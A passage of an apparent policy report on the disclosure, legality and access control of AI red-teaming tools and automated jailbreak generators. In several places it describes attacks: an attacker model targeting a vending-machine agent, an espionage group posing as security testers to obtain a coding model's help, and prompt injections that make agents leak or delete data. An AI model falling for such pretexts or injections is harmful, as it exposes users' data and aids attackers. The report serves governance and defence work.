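OpenAI followed part of this procedure with the vending machine that GPT-Red attacked. It says it disclosed the flaws, but it described the attack publicly before testing of the new safeguards was finished. The risk was small because the machine was in OpenAI's own office. Publishing that early would be much harder to defend if the agent handled customers' bank accounts.

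### When many models share a flaw

Coordinated disclosure works best when one developer owns the flaw and can fix it. A jailbreak may work on models from a dozen companies, and thousands of other businesses may have built products on those models. The finder has to decide whom to tell, and each additional recipient is another possible leak. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of leaking the report before the agreed date, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

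1 − 0.98^n

for n recipients. This is 18% for 10 recipients and 87% for 100. Telling only the largest developers keeps the secret better but leaves everyone else unprepared.

It is also hard to choose a publication date. A developer that hosts its model may add a filter within days, while another needs months to train a new version. Waiting for the slowest developer leaves the flaw in place for longer, and attackers may notice what the fastest has started to block. With an open-weight model, no delay is long enough to remove the risk, because some people will keep running the old copies.

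Ye and colleagues argue that current defences against prompt injection largely learn to recognise known attacks and leave the underlying weakness in place. If they are right, a finder who promised to wait for a complete fix might never publish. An agreement could set a fixed deadline, or allow publication once the attack success rate on the developers' main products falls below a stated level. For the second option, the parties would have to agree on a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded and on the number of tries per attack.

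Developers may also disagree about whether a flaw exists. Derczynski and colleagues note that "vulnerability" is still a vague term in AI, and that a weakness in one setting may not matter in another. For example, a bank and a publisher of horror stories could use the same model but want it to respond differently to a request for a violent scene.

Shared public records of vulnerabilities could reach some of the companies that nobody thinks to contact. garak lets its users send vulnerabilities they find directly to the AI Vulnerability Database, an open, non-profit archive. This spreads knowledge quickly, but a user who uploads a serious new flaw before reporting it privately skips the first five steps.

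### Dreadnode's decision not to contact Meta

Dreadnode released its tool and published its findings together. Anyone can install the software behind its agent, and an appendix to the paper on Llama Scout reproduces eight of the model's harmful answers, on subjects including malware and self-harm. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication. He said the work was meant mainly to raise awareness and serve as a research demonstration. He had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

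His defence is reasonable on some points. The attack techniques were already public, and he argued that organisations face a larger risk if they don't test their systems before attackers do. Llama Scout was also more than a year old, and because its weights are open, one more set of jailbreaks probably added little risk.

Advance notice could still have been useful. Meta could have tested its later models and warned companies that offered Llama Scout to customers, and those companies could have added filters. Waiting a few weeks would have done Dreadnode little harm, since its main claim, about how quickly an agent can run a test, would have been just as true a month later.

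Publishing the harmful answers is harder to justify than publishing the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues say they reproduced the answers verbatim for scientific reproducibility and to help the safety community understand and reduce such failures. But another researcher needs the attack more than the answer to reproduce a result. For at least three of the eight findings, the paper prints the answer but omits the attacker's side of the conversation "for brevity", so readers get the harmful text without the means to repeat the test. Dreadnode could have sent the full record to Meta, printed short descriptions with the dangerous parts removed, and published hashes of the answers so that it could later prove it had not altered them.

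Help Net Security's account contains no evidence that anyone misused the appendix, and one paper can't show how often researchers skip disclosure. Still, the case suggests that disclosure practice is less settled for language models than for ordinary software. Dheekonda is experienced in the field, having helped create PyRIT and an earlier Microsoft tool for attacking machine-learning systems.

The usual procedure was not designed for the number of findings that automated testing can produce. Dreadnode's agent recorded 232 critical findings in about three hours, and a developer that received 232 separate reports from each of many testers would soon stop reading them. Testers could group their findings by attack method and type of harm, and have a person confirm a few examples from each group before sending anything. This check would also catch some of the judge model's errors.

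## Who counts as a legitimate tester

Dreadnode needed no special permission to attack Llama Scout, because Meta lets people download the model and run it themselves. Someone who attacks a chatbot on another company's computers needs a better justification. There are four possible grounds:

- The owner's permission: whoever controls the system has agreed to the test.
- Professional standing: the tester has the training, job or record of someone who does this work.
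- Good faith: the tester wants the flaws fixed, takes care to avoid harm and reports the findings.
- Legal authority: a law, court or regulator entitles the tester to go ahead, whether or not the owner agrees.

Permission is the clearest of these, but it can be hard to get, and owners with something to hide have the most reason to refuse it. A shop's chatbot may run on one company's model and another company's servers, and the shop can't give permission on their behalf. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Germany's computer science society, describes the same problem with ordinary products built from many suppliers' parts. It cites a study in which more than half of the product managers contacted about testing never replied. When an independent researcher tried something similar, 15% replied and only about 13% allowed testing without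 restrictive conditions.

Professional standing is better treated as evidence of competence than as sufficient grounds for legitimacy. A locksmith's training makes him less likely to break a stranger's lock, but it doesn't entitle him to open the door. Allowing only professionals to test would also exclude some of the best testers. Two of the three researchers who independently found a class of attack like GPT-Red's listed no institution.

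Companies that treat good faith as a ground for legitimacy have to define it. IBM (2025) requires a researcher to access a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety. An outsider can check much of this from what the researcher does, but can't verify the motive.

Only legal authority can justify testing a model against its owner's wishes. That authority covers only what the law permits, and usually applies only within the country that passed the law.

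### Four hard cases

The case for requiring testers to get permission depends more on what the target system could do to other people than on who the tester is. Suppose a student tries to make a public chatbot insult her without asking the company that runs it. She has no permission, standing or legal authority, but her attempts affect only her own conversation. If she reports what she finds, it would be odd to call her illegitimate, even if the company's terms forbid the test. If the chatbot could also look up orders and send emails, she would need permission, because a successful attack might expose another customer's address.

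A company that buys ordinary access to a rival's model and attacks it has plenty of professional standing but mixed motives. Carmakers take apart competitors' cars, and customers benefit from comparisons that a manufacturer would rather not publish. However, a company that saves its findings for a sales presentation isn't primarily trying to make anyone safer. A fair test of its good faith is whether it tells the rival about serious flaws before telling customers. The findings may be accurate even if the company fails this test, so readers should judge the evidence separately from the motive. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided much of this difficulty in 2025 by agreeing to test each other's models.

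A journalist who checks whether a chatbot gives a teenager advice on self-harm does so to inform the public. This is not red teaming in the sense used here, because the journalist serves neither the owner nor a regulator. Asking permission could defeat the purpose, since the company could refuse or fix that one answer before the article appeared. The public interest can justify testing without permission, but it does not justify publishing the working attack or the full harmful answer.

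The hardest case is a government that tests a foreign model. If the model is open-weight, officials can run a copy on their own computers without intruding on anyone, as CAISI could when it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Attacking a foreign company's live service is much harder to distinguish from espionage, because the government's authority at home gives it no right to enter computers abroad. Some governments also have agencies that collect flaws for their own use. If officials find a way to make a foreign model leak its users' data and don't tell the developer, they are no longer acting for those users' safety, though their own country's laws may allow it.

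### Testing as a pretext

The state-sponsored espionage group that used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations got the model to help by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, as Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anyone can make this claim, and it costs nothing. How much it should change a provider's mind depends on how much more often genuine testers make it than criminals do:

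odds that the user is genuine, after the claim = odds before × P(claim if genuine) / P(claim if criminal)

Suppose 1,000 people ask a provider for help with an attack, of whom 900 are testers and 100 are criminals. All the testers say they are testing, and so do 90 of the criminals. Of the 990 people who say this, 900 are testers, or 91%, barely more than the 90% among everyone who asked.

Now suppose the provider checks each person's identity and employer instead, and 80% of the testers pass but only 5% of the criminals. It would admit 720 testers and 5 criminals, so 99% of those admitted would be genuine. It would also turn away 180 genuine testers, probably including many students and people who work alone. These numbers are invented, but any check strict enough to stop criminals is likely to exclude some honest people.

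Another weakness of identity checks is that they don't show what someone intends. A state-sponsored group could set up a security company with an office, a website and real employees. When a customer wants to attack a particular system, the provider should therefore also ask for evidence that the system's owner has agreed. For example, a customer can show control of a website by making a small change that only its owner could make. The espionage group could not easily have done this for the organisations it attacked.

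Even this check would not stop a criminal from practising on his own copy of a product, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine's agent, and then attacking the real one. A provider can't tell from a form what a person intends, but it can make misuse harder and keep a record of who asked for what.

### Criminal and export law

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on computer crime, requires its members to make certain acts crimes in their own law. Article 6, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), covers making, selling, obtaining, distributing or possessing a program designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, interception, or interference with data or systems. It applies only if the person charged intended that someone use the program for one of those crimes.

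The treaty's drafters considered banning only tools with no lawful use, but thought prosecutors could almost never prove that a tool had none. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool and relied on intent alone. According to the explanatory report, the compromise "will usually exclude dual-use devices". A separate paragraph excludes tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries can also opt out of the article, except for the part on distributing passwords and access codes.

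Article 6 applies to an attack generator only if the attacks amount to one of the listed crimes. A jailbreak usually doesn't seem to, because the user has a right to send messages to the chatbot and receives only text in return. A prompt injection that makes an agent hand over someone's emails or delete their files looks much more like illegal access or interference with data. A tool written mainly for such attacks would probably be covered if its maker intended them. A scanner such as garak would not be, because its developers built it for testing.

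The Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention* lists section 202c of Germany's criminal code as the country's version of the convention's Article 6. It covers anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit that crime. The section has no explicit exception for testing, and when it took effect in 2007, security researchers feared they could be prosecuted for owning ordinary tools.

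Germany's Federal Constitutional Court narrowed the section two years later, in BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). CCC's *Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, a presentation for a hacker conference, quotes the central passage. The section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it to spy on or intercept data, and only if there are outward signs of that intention. Being usable for such a crime isn't enough. The court thought most of the complainants' programs did not meet this definition, and that the complainants lacked criminal intent in any case.

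Petersen and colleagues still object that German computer crime law ignores a researcher's motive. Given the court's reading, the objection seems weaker for section 202c than for section 202a, which covers getting past a security barrier to reach data. Obtaining the means of access is enough to break section 202a, even if the person never looks at the data. Reporting a flaw may therefore mean confessing to a crime. *Raus aus der Grauzone*, an August 2026 article on the German site Netzpolitik, describes the case of Lilith Wittmann, who found a serious flaw in an app belonging to the CDU, a political party. She did not exploit it and gave the party time to fix it, but still faced a criminal complaint. The matter ended without serious consequences for her.

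A draft law from Germany's justice ministry (BMJ, 2024) aimed to separate legitimate security research from punishable conduct. It would have changed section 202a but, as Kipker points out in *The new cybercriminal law*, not section 202c. The government of the time never took it beyond the draft stage. The next government has promised legal certainty for security research, but as of late August 2026 this was still only a declaration of intent.

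It isn't clear how section 202a applies to language models. A court would have to decide whether safety training counts as a barrier that protects data. This is easier to argue when an attack extracts a customer's records than when it produces an insult that didn't exist before the attack.

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or knowledge abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement under which 42 countries coordinate such controls. In 2013 its members added controls on systems for producing, delivering and directing "intrusion software" and on the knowledge needed to develop it, but not on the intrusion software itself. The term means software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

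Researchers complained that they might need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In 2017 the members exempted technical information shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the wording on related tools, from those that operate or communicate with intrusion software to those that command and control it. A program that only writes jailbreaks probably falls outside the definition, because it produces text for a model to read, not software that defeats a computer's protections. An agent that also writes and delivers ordinary hacking code might fall within it. Tools that anyone can freely download are generally exempt, so the controls would have little effect on the open releases from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

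The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2022, the Justice Department said that prosecutors should not bring charges under it for good-faith security research, which the department defined in terms that IBM's policy closely follows. The department also said that breaking the terms of service of a website open to the public was not enough for a federal charge. A federal prosecutor is therefore unlikely to pursue the student in the earlier example just for jailbreaking a chatbot.

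The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing a tester or closing their account, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only security flaws, so someone testing a model for bias would have to argue that sending the model messages was never a crime.

### Testing for illegal material

Even the owner's permission may not be enough for some tests, because possessing a successful result can be a crime. Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example. Making such an image is illegal in the UK even if no real child was involved, so a developer can hardly test its model by trying to generate one.

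According to the government's factsheet, the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act also lets a minister create a legal defence for authorised testers. They can test whether a system was made to produce illegal material, or whether an ordinary system could be used to produce it. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it.

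The government originally proposed this power only for models built to generate child abuse imagery. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) announced that it would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The final list includes some offences that can involve written text, such as possessing guidance on how to abuse children, so the power is relevant to language models as well as image generators. Without it, a tester who got a chatbot to write such guidance could be holding an illegal document.

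The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* brought the power into force on 29 June 2026, two months after Parliament passed the Act. But the power only allows the minister to make regulations. A tester has no defence until the minister has made those regulations and authorised that tester. A developer that began testing just because the section was in force would be taking a serious legal risk.

The table compares how far these rules seem to reach. Except in the UK's case, the rules were not written with language models in mind, so the answers are interpretations of their wording, not settled law.

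| Rule | Jailbreak that produces only text | Prompt injection that takes or changes data |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Probably outside it | Covers tools made primarily for this, if the maker intends a crime |
| Germany, section 202c | Probably outside it | Covers tools made for spying on or intercepting data |
| Wassenaar controls | Probably outside them | Probably outside them, unless the tool also delivers hacking software |
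| US policy of 2022 | Rarely needed | Protects good-faith security research from federal hacking charges |
| UK testing power | Relevant if the text itself is illegal | Not relevant |

These laws leave most decisions about jailbreak tools to the people who make the tools and the companies whose models the tools attack. A researcher who studies jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be restricted by a developer's terms of service than to be prosecuted.

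### What developers' terms allow

Developers' terms have generally been stricter than the criminal law. OpenAI's terms of use have for years forbidden users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has forbidden jailbreaking without the company's authorisation. Both companies have also banned using their models' output to develop competing models, which matters to a rival that wants to train on the failures it finds.

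Developers make exceptions through bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. OpenAI's programme invites hackers acting in good faith to report bugs and security flaws. When it opened in 2023, its rules excluded problems with the content of a model's answers, so jailbreaks did not qualify. Anthropic has since paid outsiders to find jailbreaks that get past particular safeguards. A researcher still has to check whether a programme covers the model, the kind of flaw and the method, because permission to look for leaks of user data does not extend to asking a model for instructions on making a weapon.

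A smaller problem is that IBM's definition of good faith is broader than the Justice Department's. Both require researchers to avoid harming individuals and the public, but IBM's also covers harm to IBM. The company presumably meant damage to its systems, but an embarrassing result also harms the company that made the product. A developer with similar wording could try to argue that a critical but careful study had broken the rules. Terms that named the kinds of harm to avoid, such as damaged systems or exposed data, would make that argument harder to make.

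### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. Companies test their own models, but without independent research the public can't know whether those models are safe. The threat of a ban may deter researchers even if a company never carries it out. For example, a doctoral student who depends on one account for her thesis has a good reason to choose another topic.

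In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Both are necessary because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access halfway through a study. Letting developers choose which researchers get access doesn't solve the problem, because they could favour people who are unlikely to criticise them.

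In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues extended the argument to what happens after a test. They proposed standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to send each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. CyberScoop, a news site, reports that the safe harbor covers AI safety and other research into unintended behaviour. This fills a gap in older policies such as IBM's, under which a researcher who found that a model encouraged self-harm might have to argue that this was a security flaw.

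HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* advises organisations to state clearly that they consider good-faith research authorised. In many countries, hacking is a crime only if it is unauthorised, so such a statement can remove an element that a prosecutor would have to prove. The organisation in effect gives advance permission to everyone who meets its definition of good faith, including people it has never heard of.

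A company can give this permission only for its own systems. If an airline adopts HackerOne's terms for its chatbot, the developer of the underlying model can still ban a researcher who attacks it. HackerOne promises faster and safer research, but it profits when more organisations invite testing, and its announcement is not evidence that the leading developers have adopted the terms.

### Whether a safe harbour shelters criminals

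One objection to promising not to ban researchers is that criminals will use the promise as cover. Someone caught extracting malware from a chatbot could claim to be a researcher, and the developer might hesitate to close the account. Because a stated purpose is weak evidence, a promise that depended on it would protect nearly everyone.

Supporters can reply that a well-drafted safe harbour protects researchers according to their conduct. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* excludes research for extortion and tells researchers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed. Such terms would not have protected the espionage group, because an AI developer can't authorise attacks on other organisations. Bans also deter researchers who work under their own names more than they stop criminals, who can open another account under a false name.

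This is a good reply for ordinary harms. If a tester makes a chatbot produce insults or bad medical advice, the developer loses little by waiting to see whether they report it, and can restore an account it suspended by mistake. The reply is weaker when the output itself is dangerous, such as working malware, because the user may already have run the code by the time the developer learns they were not a researcher.

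For those subjects, a developer can reasonably require testers to register before they start, giving their name, their account and the kinds of harm they plan to test. A criminal could register too, but would have to give a real name or a convincing false one. The developer, or an independent body if the developer might turn away its critics, would then have to decide whom to accept.

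## Ways of granting access to attack generators

A provider (whoever controls the tool) can publish an attack generator, keep it in-house, or let some people use it under certain conditions. Graded access gives users different levels of access depending on who they are and what safeguards they maintain. A provider can also combine the levels below, for example by vetting users and logging what they do.

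| Level | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Nothing | The provider gives up control | Criminals use the tool, and nobody can recall it |
| Use through an interface, with logging | Copying or retraining the attacker model | Users must let the provider see their work | Users save the attacks, or sign up under false names |
| Hosted test that returns results but no attacks | Easy reuse of the attacks | Users can't check the scoring and may not know what to fix | The target's owner records the attacks as they arrive |
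| Vetted users only | Casual misuse | Delay, and the loss of testers who have no employer to vouch for them | A criminal passes the check or steals an approved account |
| Secure facility | Taking files away | Travel, staff and a long queue | A visitor remembers the idea, or the isolation leaks |
| Helpful-only model lent to official testers | Refusals that hide flaws from the tester | Few governments have the staff and security | Someone steals the model, or a government keeps the flaws for its own use |
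| In-house use only | Outside use, short of theft | Outsiders can neither use the tool nor check claims about it | Theft, or blind spots that nobody outside can point out |

In a hosted test, the customer gives the provider the address of a chatbot, the provider's attacker model sends it messages, and the customer gets back a success rate. This is less secure than it looks, because the messages arrive at the customer's product, where anyone with access to its records can save them. A single run like Dreadnode's could supply thousands of examples for training a copy of the attacker. The provider can prevent this by running the chatbot on computers the customer can't access, but many businesses couldn't hand over a complete copy of their product.

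A secure facility works for studying an attacker model or for attacking an open-weight model that runs in the same building. It does not work for testing a live product, because the tester can reach the product only through an outside network connection, which the facility is designed to block.

Official testers can use a helpful-only model as the attacker. They can also use one as the target, to see what a criminal could get from it if every refusal failed.

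### A university asks to test a hospital's chatbot

Suppose four university researchers ask a company for access to its strongest attacker model. They want to test whether a hospital's chatbot, which books appointments and answers questions about medicines, would show one patient's records to another.

The company first checks each researcher's identity documents and asks the university to confirm that they work there. It also gives each researcher a separate login so that it can tell who sent a forbidden message.

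The hospital then gives written permission that names the system, and posts a code from the company on its own website to prove the letter is genuine. The researchers also need the agreement of the model's developer and the firm that hosts the records, or a safe harbour that covers the work. To keep real patients out of the test, the hospital sets up a copy of the chatbot with invented patients and an outbox that doesn't send messages.

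The attacker model stays on the company's servers and can send messages only to the copy being tested. Access lasts two weeks. The researchers list three goals: revealing another patient's record, changing another patient's appointment and recommending a dangerous combination of medicines. The run stops if a real patient's name appears.

The company will also want to cap the number of attempts, which limits what the researchers can conclude. If 300 independent attempts at a goal all fail, they can conclude only that the success rate is probably below 1%, which is not very reassuring for a chatbot that thousands of patients use. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts per goal, all of them failures.

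The company logs every message in a record that neither the researchers nor the attacker model can alter, and the hospital keeps its own log for comparison. Software can check every destination address, but misuse within permitted conversations is harder to spot. If five of 500 conversations pursue a forbidden goal, a reviewer who reads 30 at random has only a 27% chance of seeing at least one of them. Reading 200 raises the chance to 92%. It makes more sense to have software pick out suspicious conversations and the reviewer add a smaller random sample. The logs also contain unpublished research, so the company should restrict who can read them, especially if it sells the model that the chatbot runs on.

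Everyone involved should agree on disclosure terms before the test begins. The researchers might agree to tell the hospital within a day about any flaw that exposes records, to tell the model's developer as well, and to publish their findings after 90 days without the text of the attacks. The company and the hospital can correct errors and ask the researchers to remove dangerous details, but they can't veto the conclusions.

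Access ends automatically after the two weeks. The company can suspend it sooner if it finds a message outside the agreed scope in the log, but not because a result is embarrassing. It must give its reasons, and somebody outside the company should hear any appeal. The researchers will still know the attacks they have seen after they lose access, so the agreement must specify who may keep copies. The hospital needs some of the copies to check that its fix works.

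Arranging all this could take longer than running the test. If the chatbot only gave out visiting hours, the researchers could use a free scanner and skip most of these arrangements.

### OpenAI's vetted access for security work

The nearest precedent is OpenAI's Daybreak, which gives vetted users models that refuse fewer requests for help with computer security. It covers hacking in general and does not include GPT-Red. The scheme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added more tiers and a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work.

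OpenAI tightened access when it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers would have it for advanced security work, followed by users of the Daybreak Blue tier. Axios also reported the restriction in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

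By late November 2026, OpenAI had two tiers above standard access. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work, while Red adds penetration testing, red teaming and developing working attacks. According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Red is open only to approved organisations.

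Almost three months after OpenAI had said that access through Blue would follow, Blue approval alone still left Astra's standard safeguards in place. OpenAI makes an exception for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval and accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list. A contract doesn't guarantee any of this access, and even approved users get the standard refusals unless Daybreak is switched on for the request.

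OpenAI lets Daybreak users test only systems that they own or are explicitly authorised to test, and users can't pass their access on to customers. The university in the example would therefore have to get Red approval as an organisation, and the hospital couldn't use that approval to run its own tests. The question about dangerous medicines would probably fall outside the scheme, because Daybreak loosens refusals about computer security and leaves other policies in force.

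OpenAI's published rules make the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope and do not describe any check with the owner of each target. This is a weaker control than the hospital's code, but much faster for a security team with hundreds of systems to test. However, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

### Schemes for outside testers

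Microsoft funds testers through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) announces unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack, who can join its red-teaming work directly.

Microsoft's gifts to research groups are small. NYU (2026) reports that one of its groups received $25,000, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a laboratory at the University of Washington. That would not usually pay for a doctoral student for a year at an American university. Because the money is unrestricted, Microsoft can't use it to steer the research towards its products. But the announcement includes no terms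 for access to models or attack tools, so a group that had no access before may still have none.

Government institutes get access through agreements with developers. The US institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that covered new models before and after release. Both companies said in 2025 that they had also given the US and UK institutes versions with safeguards removed, which in practice is the closest thing to lending out a helpful-only model. Microsoft made its own agreements in May 2026. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes work with CAISI on shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, tests that probe a system for misuse and unexpected behaviour. These arrangements are voluntary, so an institute's access depends on the developer's continued cooperation.

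People without an institutional affiliation can take part in attack testing through contests run by the security company Gray Swan. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a public prompt injection competition that opened in October with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. Public contestants attack models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with the safeguards off. It vets the participants in these contests and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

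The contests take place in simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside firms try to break out of each environment, and Gray Swan monitors the agents during contests. The rules require a person to operate each AI agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent loses the right to compete. This requirement seems sensible after the sandbox failures at OpenAI, though one person can watch only a limited number of agents at once.

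Gray Swan and the institutes mainly provide targets, Daybreak provides a capable general model, and EXTRA provides funding. None of them would give the university a specially trained attacker model to use against a hospital.

### Laws and promises that call for testing

Developers, auditors and regulators are likely to want more attack generators as testing rules multiply. The rules don't generally require an attacker model, but a developer that must test every major model and keep records will find it hard to do all of this by hand.

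| Rule or promise | What it requires | Access for testers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general models must carry out and document adversarial testing | No right for outsiders |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it must bring in outside evaluators in many cases | Promised to evaluators who meet the company's criteria |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must have an annual independent audit from 2028 | A right for the auditor the developer hires |
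| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register and stay independent from 2029 | None |
| Commitments of September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI will embed outside evaluators | Only for those the companies let in |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can use its own staff to do the adversarial testing the article requires. The European Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out, but a university has no such power.

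The code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, provides for more access. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Exceptions apply, for example when a model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe enough. Each company also sets its own criteria for admitting evaluators. The access covers only the target model, so evaluators still have to find their own attacker model.

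Illinois SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*) is the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. An auditor could therefore review how the developer ran its red teaming without attacking the model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work. It is debatable whether "materials" includes a helpful-only model, or any live use of the model.

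Under the Act, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can't easily justify refusing testers access by claiming that lending them the model would amount to a release.

The public will learn much less than the auditor. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

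California's law regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces its final text, from September 2026. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Ordinary red teaming isn't an audit of this kind, so the university researchers wouldn't have to register. The law gives auditors no right to enter a company or use its models. Their reports must list any material gaps in their access, so a developer's refusal will be on record, but the report goes to the developer and the public may never see it.

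In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. Such evaluators could see far more than an outsider with an ordinary account. But these commitments are voluntary, and an evaluator whom a company turned away would have no legal recourse.

### When a developer buys an examiner

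Under most of these arrangements, developers choose who examines their models. In 2026, OpenAI went further and bought Promptfoo, whose open-source software lets businesses test products built on language models, partly by generating attacks. A business that uses Promptfoo to compare an OpenAI model with a rival's now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns.

The purchase alone is no evidence that OpenAI has weakened a test. Anyone can inspect open-source software or keep using an old copy, and the business that runs the test chooses the goals. A rich owner may also improve the tool faster than a small firm could. Users still depend on the owner, though, for new attacks and sensible default settings. They can find a biased line of code by inspecting it, but an attack that nobody added is very hard to notice. Inspecting the public code reveals even less if the tool generates its attacks on the vendor's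 own servers.

The new state laws would keep Promptfoo out of formal audits of OpenAI. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. California bars auditors whose interests would be expected to impair their independence, and bars any auditor from auditing its own work. But neither law stops OpenAI from publishing Promptfoo's results as part of its own safety testing, though readers would have to remember that OpenAI owns Promptfoo.

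How much independence a tester loses in such a case is a matter of degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading auditors from 0 to 3 on three scales. In simplified form:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the target | Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people under audit | The same model family and tools | The system under audit |
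| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools, safeguards or hosting | The company that runs the system |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company hires | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before signing them |
| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure on any one scale can spoil the audit. If the auditor or developer won't reveal which models and tools it uses, the second grade can be at most 1.

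On the first scale, Promptfoo could have scored a 2 for testing OpenAI's models under contract before OpenAI bought it, but could score at most a 1 now. If a hospital runs Promptfoo on its own chatbot, the hospital still controls the test. The second scale then matters more, since the chatbot, the attacker model and the judge model might all come from OpenAI. The same would be true if OpenAI lent GPT-Red to outside testers. They would gain a very strong attacker, but it would come from the same model family as its targets, so they would be wise to bring another.

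To show why sharing matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering. Suppose the target and the auditor each miss a share p of faults, and a share β of those misses comes from components they have in common. Then

γ = β × p

q = (p − γ) / (1 − γ)

P(both miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × q²

where γ is the chance of a shared miss and q is the chance that either misses a fault for reasons of its own. With p = 10% and β = 0.9, the chance that both miss is 9.01%. The auditor therefore catches only about 10% of the faults that the target missed. If an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, the company hears about 5.9% of them.

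| Auditor | Missed faults caught and reported |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 8.9% |
| Internal team, independent tools and secure records | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, independent tools and secure records | 77.3% |

For a fault in which a prompt injection suppresses a warning, the figures suggest that changing the auditor's tools can matter more than changing its employer. But they follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, such as β = 0.9 and the 60% reporting rate, which nobody has measured for real audits. The grades have a similar weakness, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. A 2 for control needn't represent the same protection as a 2 for shared components, so taking the lowest grade is a cautious convention rather than a measurement.

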